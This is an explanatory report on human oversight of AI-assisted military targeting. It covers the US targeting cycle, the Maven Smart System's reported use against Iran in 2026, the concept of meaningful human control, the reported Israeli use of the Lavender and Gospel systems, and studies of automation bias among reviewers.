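# Human control of AI-assisted targeting and multi-source verification of dual-use targets

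## How targets are selected and approved, and where AI enters

Targeting is how a military chooses what to attack, ranks the targets and matches a weapon or other means to each. In the United States, analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders all take part, following a written procedure. Since 2017 the US military has been adding AI decision support systems to that procedure. These programs analyse data and recommend targets or actions to people, who decide. The programs do not release weapons, and under the procedure a person still approves each strike.

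How much protection that approval gives is disputed, more sharply since 28 February 2026, when missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, that American target data still listed as part of a naval base. One proposed remedy would require independent, current sources to confirm a target before anyone attacks it. This rule would matter most for civilian objects and for dual-use objects, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations. It would have to fit into a process that already contains several checks.

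### The six phases of the targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) gives a detailed public account of the American process. It is the doctrine for operations in which several armed services fight under one commander. Later editions may differ, but opening current joint publications online requires a military access card, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff chart (2025). The 2018 doctrine has six phases, which repeat and can overlap. The invented example of a fuel depot that an enemy navy uses at the edge of a port town shows how they connect.

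In the first phase, the joint force commander, who leads all the forces in the operation, issues guidance. It sets out the objectives, ranks the kinds of target that matter, and specifies who may validate targets or approve the target list on the commander's behalf. For example, if the commander wants to keep the enemy's ships in harbour, fuel becomes worth attacking, although nobody has yet named a particular depot.

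In target development, the second phase, analysts decide whether to propose the depot as a target. They start with the whole fuel system, from wells and refineries to pipelines and storage, and assess which parts matter most and which are vulnerable. If they choose the depot, they make a target nomination, a proposal to attack a particular object or person together with the supporting information. They open an electronic folder to hold the depot's location, imagery and function, legal notes, and any concerns about collateral damage, the unintended harm to civilians and their property. Once the folder meets the command's quality standards, the depot joins a list of candidate targets.

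A candidate can then go through optional vetting, in which national intelligence agencies examine whether the depot has the function recorded in the folder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve vetting for targets that the commander considers potentially dual-use or at high risk of mischaracterisation, reasoning that vetting everything would overload the agencies and take analysts away from the riskiest cases. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' answer. The weakness of this system is that vetting, which could expose a mistake, begins only if someone doubts the target, and an old entry that looks settled gives little cause for doubt.

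Every target needs validation, in which a board or similar body confirms that attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fight. A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. National agencies, the joint commander's staff, and the commanders of the air, land and naval forces then nominate validated targets for attack in a set period. Staff officers merge these nominations into one draft list, ranked by priority.

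In the third phase planners choose a weapon for the depot and estimate the harm it would do nearby. If the estimate exceeds the theatre's threshold, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. In the fourth phase the commander approves, rejects or amends the draft list. Staff normally brief the commander on a summary of the plan, and the commander may delegate the approval, so one signature can cover many targets. Intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns at this point, especially if a long time has passed since validation.

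The unit that will attack carries out most of the fifth phase. Planners check that the depot is at the location given in the target folder and is still relevant to the objectives. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. In the sixth phase, combat assessment, analysts judge what the strike achieved and whether to attack again.

### The database, the no-strike list and the lawyer

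People at every step consult the same target database, which in the 2018 doctrine is the Modernized Integrated Database. It holds entries on facilities, military units, equipment and population centres around the world, along with the target lists, the no-strike lists and the text of the target folders. The database copies changes continuously across hundreds of network nodes, which keeps every headquarters on the same version but also spreads any wrong entry to all of them. Two offices that agree about a building may therefore have read the same entry.

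The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main producer of military intelligence, supplies classifications of sites. But according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, the targeting officers, the lawyers and the commander in the approval chain all share the duty to check that a target is lawful. A Pentagon manual on target development had already warned in bold type that careless work could cause strategic harm to the United States and its allies, as Aftergood (2016) reported in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*.

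The database has a protective counterpart, the no-strike list, which names objects, such as schools, hospitals, embassies, and religious and cultural sites, that forces may not attack unless someone formally changes their status. The command's intelligence staff maintain the list, and doctrine calls for continuous updates. But *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that its data can be out of date. A school that is missing from the list still has legal protection, but a planner who searches the list will not find it.

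Military lawyers, called judge advocates, advise throughout. They review the selection of targets and the assignment of forces, and the Joint Chiefs want them available at every level of command. But a lawyer normally works from the target folder, so, as Just Security observes, a legal review based on an outdated classification would not have exposed the error at Minab.

The lawyers mainly apply three rules. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to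 take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The depot is an example of deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that planners know about and can schedule. Regional commands maintain databases and folders for their war plans in peacetime, so work on a fixed site can begin months or years before anyone attacks it. This leaves ample time for checking, but it also gives the information time to go out of date. The date on which someone last approved a record doesn't show the currency of its information, meaning how recently someone collected it, because a recently approved record can still rest on old observations.

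Dynamic targeting handles targets that the plan did not schedule, such as a missile launcher that appears on a road or a known site that suddenly becomes important. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define it as targeting within the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, though commentators often describe it as a matter of minutes. Sensors find a possible target, fix its identity and position, and track it. Staff then validate it, check the restrictions, choose a weapon and obtain approval. The attack and a first assessment of the result follow. When one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, the crew can complete these steps very quickly, with a much shorter approval process. The same general standards of intelligence apply as in deliberate targeting, but the target folder may contain less information.

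Policy can slow either kind far more than technology does. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners working against the Islamic State in Syria in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for a target to be approved, because for some targets they had to be certain of causing no collateral damage.

### What decision support software does

Militaries used computers in targeting before the current AI systems. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs described targeting automation as "decision support technology", urged commanders to automate where they could, and warned them against relying on it for expertise. They were most wary of automating work with perishable data, since a user might take inaccurate or expired information at face value. Newer systems are used in most stages of the targeting cycle.

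AI contributes most in target development. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from labelled pictures, mark vehicles or buildings in satellite images and drone video. Other software combines those detections with radar, intercepted signals and written reports on a single map, which is called data fusion. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can search and summarise documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Software can also sort possible targets by type and rank them by importance.

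Some tools are designed to find reasons not to strike a target. Palantir, the company that builds much of the Pentagon's targeting software, has shown a "collateral concern check" that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the search always includes the no-strike list, and the user chooses the other data, the radius and how often the search runs. A search of the no-strike list alone would miss any site the list omits. Palantir's engineers suggest adding phone location data, recent photographs and reports from aid organisations, which are more current than the list but harder to process by hand.

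In the later phases the software proposes which aircraft or missile unit should attack, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. It can pass the order to the unit. After the attack it can process damage reports and produce a new list of targets.

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, whereas a decision support system only makes recommendations. The distinction does not depend on how much computing is involved, so a system that finds the target, ranks it and picks the missile is still decision support as long as a person decides to attack. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) nevertheless argues that militaries should engineer and test both kinds as safety-critical systems, because software that passes a legal review on paper can still undermine compliance by speeding up the targeting cycle and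 adding more targets to it.

### The Maven Smart System and its use in Iran

The leading American example of AI-assisted targeting grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to sort through drone footage. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. Assaad and Dorsey describe how operators experimented with a video-analysis tool until it became a targeting tool, and they argue that such a change should prompt a new legal review.

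The current product, the Maven Smart System, is a map-based platform that runs the functions above in one place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, gives the most complete account. A possible target appears on the screen inside a yellow box. The user selects it, compares the forces that could strike it, orders the attack and watches the result. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024. The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

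The gain in speed is large, at least in exercises. In 2023 and 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell for urgent targets, with about 20 people instead of the more than 2,000 the earlier cell had drawn on. Accuracy is harder to judge from public evidence. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites early tests in which Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those tests predate much of the system's development, and recognising a tank is easier than establishing what a building is now used for.

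Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest known test. The three figures that circulate about its scale are not equally well supported.

The best-known claim is that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, ten times what had been possible before. CSIS states this without citing an official source. Just Security reports the figure more cautiously, and as the number of targets "selected", which may differ from the number struck.

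The second figure is an official count that the White House released on 8 April. It says American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) breaks down the total, including over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in the industrial base. The count does not show how many of the targets Maven proposed.

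The third comes from a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who told a federal court in June that American forces had sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". It is the firmest public link between AI and a specific number of strikes. The declaration was made in a lawsuit that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had brought against Elon Musk's company xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centres. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Justice Department seeks dismissal of Clean Air Act suit against xAI* records that the department asked the court to dismiss the case because those data centres supported military operations. The government therefore had a reason to stress how much xAI's model, Grok, had contributed. Accounts of the declaration differ on what "enabled" the strikes. Common Dreams applies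 the word to Grok, while eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* applies it to Maven as a whole and adds that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions independently.

Officials have confirmed the use of AI in more general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. The next day, at a Palantir conference, Stanley described the steps in Maven from detection to strike. The evidence that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was used inside Maven during the campaign comes mainly from press reports.

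The first figure averages out to one target every 86 seconds and the third to one every three minutes. These averages don't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people can work in parallel and a fixed site that forces struck on the first morning may have had a folder for years. For such a site, the age of the folder's contents can matter more than the speed of the final approval.

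## Human control and nominal approval

Under the American procedure a person approves every strike, but the approval does not show whether that person could have caught a mistake. The signature is the same whether an officer studies the evidence for an hour or clicks "approve" after a glance. Meaningful human control means that a person has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and is accountable for it. Nominal approval, by contrast, is a recorded sign-off that would not have stopped a wrong recommendation.

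### Origins of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Article 36 (2016), a British non-profit that scrutinises how states develop and use weapons, traces the phrase to its own earlier work. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, also credits Article 36 with the term.

The idea of meaningful human control has two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. This second premise applies directly to AI decision support systems, which leave a person to approve the use of force.

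The organisation Article 36 bases its argument for human control on the law of war, which places duties on people. Those who plan or decide on an attack must verify the objective, choose the weapon and call off the attack if circumstances require it. It concludes that a person must make a legal judgement about each attack in its particular circumstances. It is concerned that automation could stretch the meaning of "an attack" until one judgement covers a large operation with many targets. A similar problem arises when a commander signs a list of 300 targets after a summary briefing, even if no autonomous weapon is used.

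The organisation deliberately left "meaningful" open, using it for a threshold that governments still had to negotiate. It proposed that they discuss predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the objective, the technology and the surroundings; timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene; and accountability. Nearly ten years later, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, found that the term still had no universally accepted definition and that the United States criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

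Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory. They began with an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this process to include the machines that people act through, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

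Tracking requires the people and machines together to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. If children are at the target, the system should detect them and the plan should change, but the system should not report children who are not there. Good results do not prove that a system meets this condition. One image classifier separated photographs of wolves and huskies without fail, but it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

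Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system both to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Even if everyone acts in good faith, nobody meets this condition when the programmers know the software's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the software.

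An attack can be under full human control and still be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can be in control of it.

Later work has tried to turn the philosophy into criteria that engineers and officers can check. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list six dimensions of control that a NATO team developed. These are the user's freedom to choose among possible actions, ability to change what the system does, time to do both, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict its behaviour. Each is a matter of degree, and a user may have plenty of time but little understanding.

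Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal for "if-then" rules, which would specify the kind of control a person must exercise over a weapon based on its mission, where it is used and how it works. Such rules could require more from someone reviewing a building in a town than from the operator of a ship's missile defences.

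### Neighbouring terms

"Human in the loop" describes only where a person sits in a process, so it can hide differences in how much that person affects the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats the person as a component that a computer program consults, and distinguishes systems by how many of those consultations can change the result. In "trivial monitoring", the program produces one answer, which the person can only accept or stop. In "endpoint action", the person answers one real question at the end, such as which of several driving routes they prefer. In "involved interaction", the person and the program exchange questions and answers throughout.

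A commander who sees one proposed target and can only approve or reject it is doing trivial monitoring in this technical sense. Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to stop a process can still be crucial for safety. But they argue that the passive role makes a person more likely to tire, trust the machine too much, or lack the courage to stop the process.

The United States uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which the department revised in 2023. "Judgment" is a weaker requirement than "control", because people can exercise judgment before they launch a weapon even if they cannot intervene afterwards. "Appropriate" lets the level vary with the weapon and the setting. This flexibility is practical, since a ship under missile attack cannot wait for a long review, but it gives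 an inspector little to measure. The directive also concerns weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it. Neither phrase specifies how much time or what evidence a reviewer needs, and some American bills that would require human control do not define it either.

More recently, diplomats in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have discussed "nominal human control". Boardman and McNeish explain it as the risk that a system includes a person mainly to satisfy policy, with little or no ability to affect the result. In targeting, that person signs the approval. They can become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who takes the blame for a system they could not control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

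### What a real check requires

These accounts overlap enough to yield six conditions for approving a target. Suppose the enemy navy stopped using the fuel depot in the port town last year, and the depot now supplies only the town's buses. The software still recommends it as a naval target, although recent satellite images show buses at the pumps and no naval tankers. A reviewer who met all six conditions would probably reject the recommendation.

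The reviewer needs access to the underlying evidence. If the screen shows only a map, the label "naval fuel storage" and a confidence score of 94 per cent, even an expert with plenty of time cannot discover that the label is wrong. The expert can only confirm that naval fuel storage is a permitted kind of target.

Sometimes the reviewer lacks only time. They can open the images with one click, but they have 30 seconds for each target and spend it checking the coordinates.

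Competence covers the software and the data as well as the subject. An officer new to the post may have the images and enough time to study them, but not know what a naval tanker looks like from above. The officer may also mistake the date a record was approved for the date of the information in it.

A skilled reviewer with enough time can still go wrong by starting from the machine's answer. After reading "naval fuel storage", the reviewer might assume that the buses are for transporting sailors and not check further. To form an independent view, the reviewer could look at the images and write down what the site appears to be before seeing the recommendation. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite available evidence against it, test how strongly the machine's answer influences people.

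Suppose a reviewer recognises that a proposed target is a bus depot. Approving it takes one click, but refusing it requires a written defence to a superior and counts against the unit's daily quota. The reviewer has formal authority to refuse but is penalised for using it, and so may approve a doubtful target.

The remaining condition is that the reviewer must be answerable for the decision. If the system records only that "the targeting cell" approved the strike, the reviewer answers to nobody, even when every other condition is met. A conscientious reviewer would still stop the attack on the bus depot, but a careless one would face no questions, and investigators could not find out whose reasoning had failed. Making a named person answer for a strike without the evidence or time to judge it creates a moral crumple zone.

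### A counterfactual test

A military can meet these conditions on paper and still have reviewers who approve everything. A more direct test is whether the reviewer would have rejected the recommendation if it had been wrong in a way the available evidence could show.

The question adapts an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use in their account of tracking. Nozick argued that a true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. For example, a viewer might mistake a replay of last year's Wimbledon final for this year's match, which has the same players and the same winner. The viewer's belief about who won this year is true, but they would have believed the same thing if the result had been different. An approval can be correct by the same kind of luck.

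For a target review, the test has two parts:

- If the target were unlawful, and the available evidence could show this, the reviewer would reject it.
- If the target were lawful, the reviewer would approve it.

Without the requirement to approve lawful targets, a reviewer who rejected everything would pass.

A long record of agreement with the machine proves little. If 90 per cent of a system's recommendations are right, someone who approves all of them without looking will also be right 90 per cent of the time. A military could learn more by mixing nominations that it knows to be wrong into an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. The number of wrong approvals equals

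N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of recommendations, e is the machine's error rate and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch. With 1,000 recommendations and an error rate of 10 per cent, reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the errors let 20 through. Reviewers who catch none let through all 100.

"Available" has to cover the contents of the folder and any other evidence the military held or could readily have collected. Otherwise a nearly empty folder would pass the test, since nothing in it could expose a mistake. "Wrong" has to mean wrong under the law, because a reviewer who faithfully applies an overly permissive rule will approve unlawful targets. The test also does not measure answerability, and control by an anonymous reviewer would be incomplete even if that reviewer caught every error.

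### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli military's reported use of two systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza after October 2023 is the hardest publicly known test of these ideas. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender rates people. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, reports that Gospel can generate targets "almost automatically" and far faster than was previously possible.

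Human Rights Watch (2024) pieced together how Lavender probably works from press reports, a presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200 (Israel's signals intelligence unit), and a book by the unit's commander. The system scores residents of Gaza on the suspected likelihood that they belong to an armed group. It probably uses positive unlabelled learning. Developers give an algorithm data about people the military already suspects and about a much larger population whose status nobody has confirmed. The algorithm finds features that the suspects share and looks for other people who have them.

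The commander's book mentions features such as being in a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Civilians in a war zone may also do these things. Officers reportedly set the score above which someone becomes a potential target, so a lower threshold produces a longer list. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used these tools, or to what extent it combined them with other intelligence.

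The best-known claims about human review come from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who relied on unnamed intelligence officers. According to the summary in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that the target was male, despite knowing that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases. Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) quotes an officer who claimed to have "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

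If this account is accurate, the approvals were nominal. Checking a target's sex can identify a woman on a list that should contain only men, but not a man whom the system has wrongly linked to an armed group. Elliott (2024) recounts in *Expedient or Reckless?* that, according to the sources, Lavender had marked 37,000 men. An error rate of 10 per cent across that list would mean about 3,700 mistaken entries. This is not an estimate of deaths, because a place on the list did not always lead to a strike and the error rate may have changed with the threshold.

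The Israeli military rejects the account in a reply published in full by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives and describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to conduct "independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definition and any further restrictions. Its procedures also require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected collateral damage.

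Elliott summarises further checks described by two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan. They call the use of the tools "a very preliminary" part of the process, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations in a "target room". Mimran adds that lawyers and commanders sometimes send targets back. Such rejections would be evidence of a real check, but outsiders cannot tell how many errors the reviewers catch without knowing how often they happen or why.

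Parts of the denial fit poorly with other evidence. The Unit 8200 presentation described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch believes is Lavender or a system based on the same technology. The military had also earlier acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Elliott observes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews, and suggests that Israeli officials are describing the procedure on paper while the unnamed officers are describing what happened in the first weeks of the war.

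That explanation is plausible, but it depends on testimony that outsiders cannot check. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The 20-second and 10 per cent figures are therefore serious allegations rather than measurements of the whole operation.

Gospel also shows a limit of the concept. +972 Magazine's sources describe "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings, which they say the army attacked mainly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said all the attacks had a legitimate military target. If the sources are right, officers chose these buildings deliberately, knowing roughly how many civilians would die. More review time would then not have changed those decisions, because the policy the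 reviewers were applying was at fault.

### How much time each target gets

If 20 analysts each work a 12-hour shift and together must review 1,000 targets in a day, they can spend at most 14.4 minutes of one analyst's time on each target, on average. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a known unit.

20 analysts × 12 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 1,000 targets = 14.4 minutes per target

This assumes the analysts do nothing else. If meals, briefings and handovers take up a quarter of each shift, 10.8 minutes remain for each target. If two analysts must also check every target separately, each has 5.4 minutes. Giving each target a full hour of one analyst's time would take 84 analysts, even without breaks. One person spending 20 seconds per target could approve all 1,000 in less than six hours.

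Elliott attempts a similar calculation for the lawyers in the first week of the war in Gaza. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in about 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran estimates that there were at most 50 lawyers, and Elliott assumes that perhaps ten of them were working on targeting at any one time. Elliott doubts that they could have reviewed targets diligently at that pace. The figures would allow nearly 17 minutes of one lawyer's time per target. Another Israeli count, cited by +972 Magazine, is 2,687 targets in the first five days, which would allow about 27 minutes with the same ten lawyers. The result therefore depends heavily on the target count and the assumed number of lawyers.

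In a published reply to Elliott, former military lawyer Cox disputes that a lawyer must see every file. Cox considers such review good practice when numbers permit, but argues that well-trained commanders can decide many cases themselves and bring the doubtful ones to a lawyer.

Earlier reviews of fixed targets complicate these averages, as they do the strike rates reported from Iran. Elliott accepts that the Israeli military had probably already validated some of its targets, such as sites that militants had repeatedly used to launch rockets. If half of the 1,000 targets in the illustration need only a five-minute check for changes, almost 24 minutes are available for each of the other 500.

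An earlier review covers only the facts that existed at the time. Five minutes may be enough to compare a new image with an old one, but without a new image the analyst can only reread the old folder, and extra time will not help much.

### Control across the whole process

Many specialists think the final approval is the wrong place to look for human control. Ekelhof, as summarised by Calvert, argues that many people share control over military decisions, including some with no direct link to the weapon. Boardman and McNeish likewise trace control through regulation, design, testing, training and the rules of engagement. As Lavender reportedly worked, the officers who set the threshold could affect more people with one decision than a reviewer could in a week. Roorda goes further, arguing that commanders who properly follow NATO's targeting procedure can keep sufficient control of an autonomous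 weapon even without a human operator at the moment of attack.

The objection is right that many errors begin in the database. If it wrongly lists a bus depot as a naval site, correcting the entry once is better than hoping every later reviewer notices the mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control a weapon without being close to it in space or time. But they doubt the existing procedures are enough, because a commander can follow every step and still misunderstand what the software can do.

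Spreading control over the process also creates a danger that people at each stage will rely on others to catch errors. Developers may expect analysts to catch false detections, analysts may expect a lawyer to question doubtful cases, and the lawyer may assume that the folder is accurate. Applying the counterfactual test to the whole chain can reveal this problem. For each likely kind of error, someone should be able to name the person who would have stopped it. A developer can test whether the software confuses buses with naval tankers, and a database manager can flag an old entry, but only someone checking shortly before the strike can discover that families moved into the building the day before.

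Late review can work when the reviewer has the means to do it. Cox recalls taking part in thousands of reviews as a military lawyer and several times raising a concern that averted civilian casualties. This is one person's recollection, and Cox stresses that the fighting in Afghanistan, where some of this work took place, was on a far smaller scale than the war in Gaza.

Software can also remove a check by merging two stages. Mimran and Dahan describe an Israeli tool called Fire Factory as an "amalgamate" of target development and the choice of weapons. Elliott considers this dangerous because the officers responsible for strikes should not also decide what counts as a target. Cox disagrees, arguing that intelligence and operations staff protect civilians better when they work closely together. Both positions are compatible with the test if someone in the merged team examines the evidence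 and can refuse.

### Human checks and better machines

People get tired, overlook things and act in anger. If software made fewer mistakes than they do, adding a human check might leave civilians less protected. The delay can also lead to deaths, such as when a rocket launcher is about to fire on a town. RUSI accepts that AI could improve targeting, although it finds that Israel's use of AI in Gaza favoured speed over accuracy.

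The strength of this argument depends on how often reviewers correct the machine and how often they wrongly overrule it. Suppose a very good system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewers catch half of the errors, which prevents ten wrongful attacks, but they also reject 5 per cent of the 980 correct recommendations, which delays or prevents 49 lawful attacks. The review may do more harm than good if those 49 targets are launchers ready to fire, but if they are warehouses, the attacker can usually collect more evidence and strike later.

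There is little public evidence that machines have reached this standard on the questions that matter most, such as whether a person belongs to an armed group or what a building is for. These judgements are harder to test than recognising an object in an image. To measure a system's error rate, someone has to check a sample of its recommendations against better evidence, so a claim that the machine outperforms people depends on careful human verification.

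Under the legal argument from Article 36, a person must judge the attack no matter how accurate the machine is. That person can still rely on good software, including software that searches for reasons not to strike. The case for waiving a slower check is strongest for urgent, moving threats. When the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, waiting an extra hour usually does the attacker little harm and gives the reviewer time to find out who uses the building now.

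## Do human reviewers catch machine errors?

Trusting a machine too much leads to automation bias. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which reviewers reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement.

Relying on automated systems when they are wrong and rejecting them when they are right have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003 that killed three people. The missile's automated tracking and identification failed, and standard practice was to rely on the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft,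 but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Accidents don't show how often reviewers make either mistake. To measure that, researchers give people a task with known answers, offer them advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how often they take it.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The cadets took the test in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey in nine countries. To make the two groups similar, the researchers kept only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

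Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail shape with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In the five easier rounds they could see enough to work out the right answer, but in the harder rounds the image completely hid one of the features.

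Each participant answered first and then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, or as still undergoing testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it.

The public deferred more than the cadets did:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
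| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row shows the rate of automation bias, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public, do not overlap. Kahn and colleagues also report lower raw rates of 3.9 and 9 per cent, but those are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

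Participants changed their answers about as often with human advice as with AI advice. Cadets did so in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, and members of the public in 12.1 and 11.1 per cent respectively. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a willingness to take advice from anyone.

The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to see many beneficial uses for it, but they also worried more about its dangers. They tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public tended to agree.

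The result for algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their total of 516 cadet rounds is close to the number of easier rounds in which the cadets would have received any AI advice at all:

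236 cadets × 5 easier rounds × 4/9 with AI advice ≈ 524

The total may therefore include people who answered correctly and kept their answer when the AI gave the same one, which is not aversion. If so, the 45 per cent is much too high, and the rates of automation bias are too low, because people whose first answer was already wrong had no correct answer to give up.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps to explain the cadets' lower automation bias, but they did not test this, and nobody was randomly assigned to receive the training. Only 45 per cent of the invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit, and AI chatbots came into wide use between the two surveys. Members of the public also scored barely better than chance during practice, so many of them had little reason to trust their first answer. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this last concern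 but does not remove it.

### How knowledge and doubt affect deference

In their 2022 survey experiment, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, several of its allies, Russia and China. They predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would overestimate both AI and their own understanding, and people who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should.

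In a survey of 9,000 people, those with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little more showed automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. This raises the possibility that a one-day course could make cautious officers overconfident, but the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course. The results for people with the most background are also weak evidence about real experts, because only 25 respondents answered the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. Scores for AI background depended mostly on how familiar respondents said they were with the technology and how much they had used it.

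In the cadet study, background in AI did not predict automation bias, but the analysis tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curved relationship.

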